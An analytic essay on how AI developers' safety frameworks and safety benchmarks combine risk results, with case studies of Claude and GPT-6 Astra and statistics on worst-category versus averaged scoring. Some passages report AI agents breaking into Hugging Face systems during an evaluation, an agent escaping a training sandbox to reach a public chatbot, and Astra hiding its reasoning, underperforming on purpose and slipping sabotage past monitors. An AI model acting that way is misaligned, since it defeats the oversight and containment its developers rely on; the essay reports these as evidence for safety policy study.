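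OpenAI is also adding requirements that don't depend on a threshold in any particular domain. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, organizes safeguards by stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

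Of these processes, Anthropic's leaves the most room for good results in one area to offset bad results in another. Every three to six months, the company publishes a risk report that assesses the remaining risk from each threat, gives an overall assessment and explains whether the models' benefits justify the risks. The policy does not require the safeguards for every threshold to be adequate before a release. In principle, Anthropic could decide that a model's medical benefits outweigh a high risk of sabotage, or that strong protection against weapons makes the overall risk tolerable.

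The separate assessments would at least make such a trade visible. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if it adds little to the risk already posed by other companies' models.

Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force in 2025, the company could deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the capability thresholds, or if it had crossed one and the required safeguards were in place. If Anthropic couldn't put those safeguards in place immediately, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

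### OpenAI's 2023 framework and the GPT-4o scorecard

OpenAI used to publish an overall risk level for each model. The trial version of its Preparedness Framework, released on 18 December 2023, rated models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy (OpenAI, 2023). A model's overall level was the highest of its four ratings. OpenAI could release a model only if its level after safeguards was Medium or below, and could develop it further only if that level was High or below.

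OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, a safety report from August 2024, applied the rule:

| Category | Rating |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low |
| Biological threats | Low |
| Persuasion | Medium |
| Model autonomy | Low |
| **Overall** | **Medium** |

If Low counts as 1 and Critical as 4, GPT-4o's average would be 1.25, which rounds to Low. The choice of rule didn't affect the release, since OpenAI could release a model at either level. But a model rated Critical in one category and Low in the other three would average 1.75, which rounds to Medium, so OpenAI could have released it. Under the highest-category rule, OpenAI wouldn't even have been allowed to continue developing it.

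GPT-4o's persuasion rating also shows how a few results can raise the rating of a whole category. OpenAI compared political articles written by the model with articles by professional writers. The model's articles weren't more persuasive overall, but they were in three of 12 cases, and OpenAI concluded that the model's text had just crossed into Medium. It rated the model's voice Low for persuasion and gave the category the higher of the two ratings, Medium.

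OpenAI's current framework has no overall level. The company removed the terms Low and Medium because they had played no practical part in its work, and it stopped tracking persuasion because that risk didn't meet its criteria for severe harm. Today, GPT-4o's three Low ratings would therefore have no label, and persuasion, the category that made the model Medium overall, would not be rated.

The rule across categories remained non-compensatory after the overall level was dropped. Because the overall level was the highest category rating, requiring it to be Medium or below was the same as requiring every category to be Medium or below. The current version states the requirement by category, with separate safeguards for each crossed threshold. Readers no longer get a one-word warning that a model has reached a certain level in at least one category.

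In 2023, OpenAI judged safeguards by repeating its capability tests on the model with the safeguards switched on and giving the model a new rating. It now calls that approach flawed and assesses how well each safeguard works instead. A low score on a repeated test might show only that the model refused the questions, not that it would withstand a determined attacker.

Anthropic's first policy used a similar label, assigning an AI Safety Level to each model as well as to sets of safeguards. Since October 2024, the term has referred only to safeguards, which lets Anthropic match protections to particular capabilities. The company later explained that capability thresholds don't naturally group into levels. A model can be close to automating research without being especially helpful to someone making a weapon, and a single level would hide that difference.

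### What the EU code and California's law require

Developers can voluntarily use the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, names four systemic risks that developers have to assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The assessment has separate parts for identifying a risk, analysing it and deciding whether to accept it. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample framework based mainly on this chapter.

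A developer that signs the code has to decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable on its own and whether the overall systemic risk is too. It may proceed with developing or releasing the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. A low risk of cyberattacks therefore can't make up for an unacceptable risk of biological weapons, and a model that passes every separate check can still fail the overall one.

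The overall check addresses a weakness of purely gated rules, which can pass a model that is close to several limits at once. Suppose a developer accepts up to a 1.5% chance of a catastrophe from each of four independent risks, and a model has a 1% chance for each. The model is within all four limits, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 3.9%. The code leaves developers to decide how to judge the overall risk, and few of these risks have trusted probability estimates.

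OpenAI publicly summarizes how it complies with the code in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. For cyberattacks and CBRN, the upper two of the framework's three risk tiers closely follow the High and Critical thresholds of the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI also sets exploratory tiers for loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, which it considers easier to address by monitoring models after release. Before accepting the remaining risk, OpenAI reviews the tiers for each category and adds a safety margin. Its description of that review gives no method for combining the four risks into an overall risk.

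The tiers for loss of control can be hard to apply when a model's abilities are uneven. Tier 2 describes a model that works about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI doesn't explain where it would place a model that evades detection but performs below expert level on those tasks. If Tier 2 requires both abilities, such a model would stay in Tier 1.

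California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain, among other things, how the developer:

- sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- chooses safeguards based on those assessments
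- reviews whether the safeguards are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively within the company

The law defines catastrophic risk but doesn't set capability thresholds or prescribe a way to combine results, so a developer could comply by using either a gated rule or a documented overall judgment. Once a developer has published its framework, it can be penalized up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow it.

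The legal definition also covers smaller disasters than OpenAI's voluntary framework. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risks of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the *Preparedness Framework* addresses thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model might therefore pose a risk covered by the law that is well below the level of harm addressed by OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds.

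OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework*, not its *Preparedness Framework*, as the document that California's law requires. Anthropic also addresses the law's definitions in a separate compliance framework, and describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary. If either company broke a rule that appears only in its voluntary policy (the *Preparedness Framework* or the *Responsible Scaling Policy*), it would not necessarily break the law.

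## Do the thresholds bind in practice?

Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have announced several decisions to strengthen safeguards based on a model's abilities in one domain alone. Neither company argued that weak abilities in other domains made the safeguards unnecessary, so the gated rule worked across domains as written. In most cases, though, the developer hadn't shown that the model crossed the threshold, and no threshold in the table stopped a release.

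| Model | Domain | Developer's judgement | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | CBRN weapons | Could not rule out a crossing | Release with new filters and stronger security |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Biological and chemical | Treated as High without definitive evidence | Release with safeguards against misuse |
| GPT-6 Astra (August to September 2026) | Cybersecurity | Could not rule out Critical, then judged it reached | Pauses in some work; release after 27 days with limited access to cyber abilities |
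| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Treated as reaching the threshold | Policy calls for keeping or improving current protections |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Novel chemical or biological weapons | Judged below the threshold | No extra measures required by this threshold |

### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

Claude Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic deployed under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which requires stricter protections than the baseline for its earlier models. Anthropic explained that its policy at the time called for ASL-3 unless it had determined that a model was far enough below the threshold for helping people with basic technical training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy therefore called for ASL-3 even when Anthropic was unsure whether a model had reached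 the threshold.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some proxy tasks for weapons work, including tasks about acquiring a virus. Some outside testers found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4 improved only modestly and did not come near the threshold. Anthropic also determined that Opus 4 did not need the stricter ASL-4 protections, which its policy required it to check before any release under ASL-3.

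After launching Sonnet 3.7 and before it had these results, Anthropic decided to give its next top model the stricter protections whether or not tests showed a need for them. It wanted the protections ready in time and expected to have to refine them. The threshold therefore influenced what Anthropic built before the company had shown that any model reached it, and a simple list of crossings would not show this effect.

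Anthropic added separate language models that check prompts and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. These filters at first covered only biological weapons, although the threshold covered all CBRN weapons. The company protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, including a two-person rule for access and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. It reserved the right to drop the ASL-3 measures if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

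### OpenAI's first High rating in biology

In June 2025, OpenAI's models were approaching the High threshold for biology, and the company outlined the safeguards and tests it was preparing, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The first model it treated as High was ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser and other tools and was released in July. In the model's system card, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

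A High rating in one category was enough for OpenAI to apply the biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent, even though the company did not rate it High in cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. These safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and using classifiers to monitor its output.

The company prepared for High cyber abilities in a similar way. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported in December that the company was planning as though new models could pose a High risk. The following February, the company released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

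Precaution was a relatively small burden in the two biology cases. Anthropic expected its filters to add only moderate computing costs, and neither company had to withhold its model. A developer has more reason to insist on proof that a model has crossed a threshold when crossing it would delay a release, so OpenAI's Astra is a harder test of whether thresholds bind.

### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

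On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

The evidence was more direct than in the biology cases. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the test material in training, OpenAI built another version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

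In expert-led tests, Astra built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as a hardened browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI still had to use judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems and the announcement describes success against one browser and one operating system.

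OpenAI's announcements of 7 August and 1 September give no results for Astra in biology or self-improvement, and a gated rule doesn't require them.

### What the Critical rating changed

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI's framework calls for development to halt entirely until the company has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and continued the rest. That may satisfy the framework if the new requirements count as the specified safeguards, but OpenAI itself decides whether they do.

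The effect of the threshold is hard to separate from that of an accident. Before the Astra finding, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Astra was not involved. OpenAI attributes a two-week pause in some frontier training to this incident. On 18 August, it gave both the incident and the preliminary Astra results as reasons for slowing down, and it held back a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August.

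The threshold had clearer effects on how OpenAI used Astra internally. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the framework required safeguards even before an outside release. OpenAI encrypted saved versions of the model and tightened access to them. Astra also had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before OpenAI made it widely available to staff as a coding agent.

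OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing that the model was Critical. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that these limits would also block some legitimate work on fixing security flaws.

### Did the safeguards meet the standard?

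OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Some of the evidence is strong. On a set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Astra did not refuse the other 8.5%, so OpenAI also relies on filters, restricted access and monitoring.

OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack nearby security infrastructure instead of solving an assigned task. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. In a later update to the system card, OpenAI cautioned that observing no failures does not show a model is reliable in other settings.

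One safeguard, monitoring, had become weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI considers good alignment the primary protection and monitoring an additional layer.

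Better behaviour in alignment tests partly offset weaker monitoring within the same domain, although the tests are less informative if a model can hide what it is doing. OpenAI's framework leaves the company to judge whether several imperfect cyber safeguards are good enough together.

### Anthropic's biology judgements in 2026

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as reaching the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns non-novel weapons. The ability this threshold describes is close to the one Anthropic could not rule out in Opus 4. Anthropic's policy calls for keeping or improving its existing protections, so Opus 5.5 did not trigger a new kind of safeguard.

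In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in a review of the model, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability in advance. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic also rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low, but that rating came from a separate assessment and did not decide the biology question.

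The Mythos judgement mattered less than Astra's Critical rating, because even a correct judgement about a threshold constrains a company only as much as the measures attached to that threshold. If Mythos 5.2 had crossed the higher threshold, Anthropic would have been committed only to its own plan, which is milder than the measures it recommends for the whole industry.

### Thresholds without numbers

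The Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make theirs measurable. Without numbers, an outsider can't easily show that a company should have declared a threshold crossed sooner. A company can also reinterpret a threshold that uses words such as "significantly" and "many" without changing its text.

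A model may have already seen the material in a fixed test, which is a separate problem from those that led Anthropic to move away from such tests. Astra might have seen ExploitBench material, so a limit set in advance on that benchmark would have been hard to interpret in August. OpenAI needed new problems and expert tests to reach a firmer conclusion.

xAI's framework has numerical limits, but the Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking a breach to a decision about release, so the limits are effectively non-binding. A useful numerical limit would come with a rule for who must act when a model exceeds it and what they must do. If the number is only a rough sign of danger, the rule could require a fuller investigation with a deadline rather than an automatic halt.

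### Who can overrule the advisers?

OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and the Future of Life Institute wants the company to remove this power. The concern is understandable because these leaders also have to meet commercial goals.

Letting the chief executive overrule an internal advisory group in either direction protects the public less than letting them only add safeguards, which would resemble the one-way adjustment in Anthropic's draft jailbreak scale. There is still a case for giving the chief executive the final decision, because they answer to the board in a way that the group does not. Leaders can also reject a recommendation because they want more caution.

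OpenAI's announcements about Astra give the company's conclusions but leave out the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, so readers can't tell whether the leadership followed it. Publishing the recommendation alongside the decision would reveal any override while still leaving the decision to the chief executive.

Advisers also depend on the staff who gather evidence for them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

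### When safeguards depend on competitors

A clause on competitors lets OpenAI relax its safeguards after another developer releases a poorly protected model. The argument for the clause is that strong safeguards on one model prevent less harm if attackers can use another.

Suppose developer A protects a dangerous model well and developer B barely protects a similar one. A clause like OpenAI's, which requires A to stay more protective than B, would let A reduce its safeguards until they were only slightly better than B's. B could not then use the same clause to weaken its own safeguards, because A's would still be better, so the two could not keep lowering them in turn.

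OpenAI can use the clause only if the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, which should prevent the worst uses. However, OpenAI judges this itself, and small increases from several developers could add up to a large one. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its announcements about Astra.

Anthropic applies competitive conditions to delays, not to individual safeguards. The conditions are that Anthropic has a clear lead or that every close competitor has strong safety measures. Neither would hold if several companies were close together and one was careless, which is also when competitive pressure to take risks is likely to be high.

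### Weaker commitments to pause

These policies once commonly included a commitment to stop development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt if dangerous capabilities emerge before a developer can put the right protections in place.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks in general. The institute asked Anthropic to reverse the change in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding".

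In May 2025, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Its 2026 policy makes a delay depend on competitors. Anthropic argues that the least careful developers would otherwise set the pace. That argument is serious, but it also applied in 2025, and it would justify continuing in nearly any close race.

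The change at OpenAI is harder to assess. The current framework allows development of a model with Critical capabilities if the safeguards are good enough, whereas the 2023 version prohibited it if the model was still Critical after safeguards. Astra might have passed the older rule, because OpenAI would have rated it with its safeguards switched on.

Companies have also called for industry-wide pauses. OpenAI supports compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, even if that holds back its models' capabilities. The Future of Life Institute objects that such proposals would take effect only if several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms they could all verify. The proposals also do not specify what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

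Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This is a reason to be careful with the institute's harsher judgements, such as "entirely inadequate", but it doesn't affect the comparison between Anthropic's old and new wording. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so its report could not cover OpenAI's later pauses.

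### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI's broadest pause followed a security failure rather than a new capability rating. On 20 September, an AI agent doing a search task in a training run was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and reached a public chatbot service. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reported that OpenAI's security upgrades after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

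According to OpenAI's explanation, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the safety case for the training run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. After an incident showed a gap in the network controls, OpenAI stopped the run. It then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further.

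The pause ended on 1 October, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and continually uses its strongest models to test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

A capability threshold would not have detected this problem. OpenAI had already rated Astra Critical and released it, and the gap in the network filter did not depend on the agent becoming more capable. The company acted because a specific assumption proved false. This works like a gated rule, since one failed assumption can stop a training run even if every other safeguard works.

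The disadvantage is that something has to go wrong first. In this case, the agent reached a chatbot, and OpenAI had time to respond. A more harmful action might have been impossible to undo. OpenAI also decided for itself how long the pause should last, so the episode shows only that a company can stop voluntarily.

OpenAI paused major work twice in two months without waiting for its competitors, even though it described the cost of the earlier security changes and delays as great. This weakens the claim that a leading developer can't risk stopping alone. But both pauses were short, so they don't show that OpenAI would wait several months for better safeguards while a competitor moved ahead.

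### How much does a gated rule constrain a developer?

In these cases, thresholds affected when developers prepared safeguards, which safeguards they added, and who could use a model's most dangerous abilities. Developers could have avoided these constraints if their results had been averaged across domains.

The constraint is much weaker once a developer assesses its own safeguards. OpenAI could not offset Astra's Critical rating with a good result elsewhere, but it could decide that the model was safe enough to release. Unless developers sometimes find their safeguards inadequate and withhold a model, the threshold only requires them to add safeguards.

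The closest example of a binding threshold is Anthropic's earlier Mythos model, but it does not fit the company's framework because Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. The Future of Life Institute reports that Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, across almost every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks without human guidance. The institute cites Mythos as an example of a system its developer judged too dangerous to release without strong restrictions.

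In June 2026, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds. Anthropic had been more cautious with Mythos than its published thresholds required, and the government did not need Anthropic to agree that Fable 5 had crossed a threshold before ordering its suspension.

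## What can go wrong with averages and with worst-category rules?

Frontier safety frameworks let companies use their own judgement for much of how results are combined. A benchmark uses a formula, so anyone can work out in advance where it will fail. A worst-category rule bases the grade on a single result, so a wrong or trivial result can decide it. An average uses every result, so one mistake has little effect on the grade, but one real failure may also barely lower it.

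### Dilution

With twelve equally weighted categories, a rise in one moves the average by a twelfth of that rise. If a system's violation rate for weapons goes from 1% to 7% and the other eleven categories stay at 1%, the average rises to 1.5%, while the worst category's rate rises to 7%.

Under the worst-category rule, by contrast, the grade depends only on the worst result. Once weapons is at 7%, the other eleven categories could also rise to 7% without changing the grade, although the average would go from 1.5% to 7%.

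### Random error

A benchmark uses a sample of prompts, so the measured rate differs somewhat from the true one. If the true rate is p and a category has n prompts, the standard error (the typical size of this difference) is √(p(1 − p)/n).

If a system has a true rate of 1% in all twelve categories, some measured rates will be a little too high and others too low, and the worst-category rule always reports the highest. The largest of 12 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.63 standard errors above the mean. With 1,000 prompts per category, the expected worst rate is therefore 1% + 1.63 × 0.315%, or about 1.5%. With 100 prompts, it is 1% + 1.63 × 0.995%, or about 2.6%.

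| | 1,000 prompts per category | 100 prompts per category |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of one category's rate | 0.31 points | 0.99 points |
| Expected rate in the worst of 12 categories | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| Standard error of the pooled rate | 0.09 points | 0.29 points |
| Range containing the pooled rate in 95% of tests | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0.4% to 1.6% |

On average, the pooled rate is correct but the worst category's rate is too high. The normal approximation underestimates this bias for small samples. An exact calculation with 100 prompts gives 2.9%.

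Chance alone can lower a system's grade when the lowest category grade decides the overall grade. Suppose a publisher uses this rule with the grade bands of AILuminate's version 1.0, and the reference rate is exactly 1% in every category. A system exactly as safe as the reference would be graded Fair or worse in nearly two thirds of tests, because at least one category would reach 1.5 times the reference rate by chance. The system's pooled rate across all categories would almost never reach that level.

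At the much higher rates that AILuminate currently measures, the effect is small. For a true rate of 20% and 1,000 prompts per category, the expected worst rate is about 22%, or 1.1 times the true rate. But the problem grows as systems get safer. A system with a true rate of 0.1% in every category, which is the limit for Excellent, would meet that limit in all twelve categories in only about one test in 40, although its pooled rate would meet it more than half the time.

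Random error also affects how easily testers can detect a real change under each rule. Pooling twelve equal categories divides the standard error by √12, or about 3.5. If every category gets worse by the same amount, the change is therefore 3.5 times as clear in the pooled rate as in any one category. A change in only one category is 3.5 times less clear in the pooled rate, because pooling divides the change by 12 and the error by only 3.5. Checking categories separately loses part of that advantage because it gives twelve chances of a false alarm. With 1,000 prompts per category and a 5% chance of any false alarm, a rise from 1% in one category has to be about 1 point for a tester to detect it by checking categories separately, and about 1.9 points for a tester who sees only the pooled rate.

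An unweighted mean is less precise than a pooled rate when the categories differ in size. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) notes that the sampling error of an equally weighted score behaves like that of its smallest benchmark. If HELM Safety's five datasets were all used at full size and a model failed 5% of the prompts in each, the 100 prompts of SimpleSafetyTests would account for about two thirds of the variance in the mean.

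### Remedies for random error

Halving the error takes four times as many prompts. If a system's true rate is 1%, a publisher would need about 26,000 prompts per category to bring the expected worst rate down to 1.1%.

Those prompts would also have to be varied. Vidgen and colleagues made the 43,090 prompts in version 0.5 of AILuminate by putting 725 sentence fragments into templates, and the 2,290 weapons prompts came from only 110 fragments. If a system tends to respond the same way to all prompts built on the same fragment, the effective sample size is closer to 110 than to 2,290.

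Confidence bounds require fewer resources, and a publisher can use them in two ways. The first is to fail a system only if the lower bound of a category's rate exceeds the limit. With a 1% limit and twelve categories, keeping the chance of any false alarm below 5% means failing a system only if a category's measured rate is at least 2% with 1,000 prompts per category, or at least 5% with 100. The drawback is that a smaller test is easier to pass.

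The second way is to pass a system only if the upper bound is below the limit in every category. A category with a limit of 1% then needs at least 299 prompts, even if the system has no violations, and no system can pass with only 100. This rule gives developers a reason to want more testing, so it suits a high-stakes trigger better.

A simpler check is to test the worst category again with new prompts. A rule that picks the worst result tends to pick one that was made worse by chance. The second result doesn't have this bias because it wasn't used to choose the category.

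None of this corrects errors in the judging. AILuminate's false alarms, for example, would remain in a sample of any size. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 wordings of a judge model's instructions on answers from six models. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks, but models in the middle swapped theirs. Some HarmBench categories were far more sensitive to the wording than others, so under a worst-category rule, a new wording could change which category determines the grade.

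### Severity

Equal weights ignore differences in severity between categories, and most benchmarks also ignore them within a category. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

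A worst-category rule doesn't solve this, because the category with the highest rate is often not the most dangerous one. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) gives these rates of unsafe responses without jailbreaks, across the systems tested:

| Hazard category | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% |
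| Hate | 17.71% |
| Sexual content | 20.31% |

If one system had these rates and its grade depended only on the highest, the sexual content rate would set the grade. The weapons rate could rise more than fivefold without changing the grade. With jailbreaks, intellectual property had the highest rate, 22.66%, and child sexual exploitation had the lowest, 14.78%. A rule meant to expose the worst failure would then base the grade on intellectual property rather than child sexual exploitation.

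Comparing each category with its own reference rate, as AILuminate does, stops categories with naturally high rates from dominating the overall grade. But reference rates are based on how other systems behave rather than on what is tolerable. In AILuminate's published cut-offs, the reference rate is 24.4% for weapons and 11.1% for hate, so the limits are looser for weapons, the more dangerous hazard. A system with rates of 30% for weapons and 20% for hate would be Good on weapons and Fair on hate, so a worst-category rule would base its overall grade on hate.

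The choice of reference rates can reverse the ranking of two systems when each is graded on its worst category. Suppose system A has rates of 10% for weapons and 20% for hate, and system B has the reverse. If the reference rates are 20% for weapons and 10% for hate, A's worst ratio to the reference is 2 and B's is 1, so B ranks first. Swapping the two reference rates puts A first. With a pooled rate, a different reference can change the grades but not which system ranks higher.

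A category may score worst only because its prompts are harder. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that success rates for two kinds of risk are comparable if the prompts reflect what real users ask, but not if a dataset's developers chose them by arbitrary rules of thumb. Prompt difficulty affects averages too, but at least every system is tested on the same mix of prompts.

Some publishers put severity into the score itself. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific risks, scores a response as

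S = H × R × (E + N) / 8

H is the severity of the request, from 1 to 5. R is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it doesn't. E and N, each from 1 to 4, measure how usable the response is and how much new risk it adds. Even the weakest answer to a request of severity 5 scores 1.25, more than the 1 scored by the fullest answer to a request of severity 1. This is much better than counting each answer as one violation. But averaging the scores still lets five fewer mild answers offset one extra answer of the most severe kind, and a factor of five seems small for the difference between a nuisance and a mass-casualty weapon.

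Yu and colleagues also recommend multiplying a failure rate by how often real users make that kind of request. This improves an estimate of everyday exposure, but the total also needs a severity weight, because so few users ask about weapons that the category would otherwise barely count.

A model's capability matters too, because a stronger model can do more damage with the same failure. The dashboard in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* lets users combine a safety score s with a capability score c as s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w. With w at 0.5, a model with a safety score of 90 and a capability score of 60 gets 60, while a much less safe but weaker model, with a safety score of 60 and a capability score of 10, gets 73. The combined score may be a fair estimate of the danger, but it is a poor measure of how well the developer made its model safe.

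### Category boundaries

Someone has to decide whether chemical weapons are a category or part of one. Take twelve categories of 1,000 prompts, in which a system has a rate of 5% for weapons and 1% for everything else. All 50 of its weapons violations come from 250 prompts about chemical weapons. The same answers give these results under three ways of drawing the boundaries:

| Categories | Pooled rate | Unweighted mean | Worst category |
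|---|---|---|---|
| Original twelve | 1.33% | 1.33% | 5% |
| Thirteen, with chemical weapons split off | 1.33% | 2.38% | 20% |
| Nine, with weapons merged into three others | 1.33% | 1.11% | 2% |

Splitting or merging categories never changes the pooled rate, because that rate doesn't depend on category boundaries. Splitting a category can only raise the worst category's rate or leave it unchanged, and merging categories can only lower it or leave it unchanged. This is because a category's rate is an average of the rates of its parts, so at least one part must be at least as bad as the whole. The unweighted mean of the category rates can rise or fall in either case.

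A developer judged by its worst category would prefer broad categories, and a critic would prefer narrow ones, so the publisher should set the categories before seeing any results.

Random error becomes a problem again when categories are very narrow. AIR-Bench covers 314 specific risks with about 18 prompts each. A model with a true refusal rate of 99% for every risk would still fail two or more prompts for at least one risk in nearly 99 of 100 runs of the benchmark, so its worst category would have a failure rate of at least 11%.

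Some categories exist only because of how a publisher sorted the prompts. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, "Other" has the highest average rate of unsafe responses to adversarial questions, at 23.59%, just ahead of sexual and vulgar content at 23.03%. A buyer would learn almost nothing about what to fix from a worst-category grade based on "Other".

### What correlated scores imply

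Whether two categories belong together depends partly on how models score on them. If models that do well on one always do well on the other, separate scores add little, but if the scores are unrelated, an average hides how a model did on each.

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published a study of this kind. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected the answers of 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 prompts in total. Item response theory is a statistical method from human testing that estimates a test-taker's ability and the properties of each question together. In their version, the chance that a model gives the desired answer is

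P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a is how sharply the prompt separates better models from worse ones. When θ equals b, the chance is one half.

They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately. They then ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits that would explain the correlations between the eight abilities, on the 134 models with a valid score on every prompt. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models and fitted badly. Two factors explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

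| Factor | Benchmarks | What the correlations show |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard | HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89; both correlate at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Almost unrelated to refusal strictness (0.01) |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | The two correlate at 0.58; the factor correlates at 0.65 with refusal strictness |

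OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous, and models that refuse harmful requests more often tend to do worse on it. Five of the eight benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, but those five are spread across all three factors, so a benchmark's label is a poor guide to its factor.

The names of the factors only summarize which benchmarks go together. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are confident that there are at least two factors, but can't clearly decide between two and three. The models range from about a billion parameters to a trillion, so correlations might differ among only the safest models.

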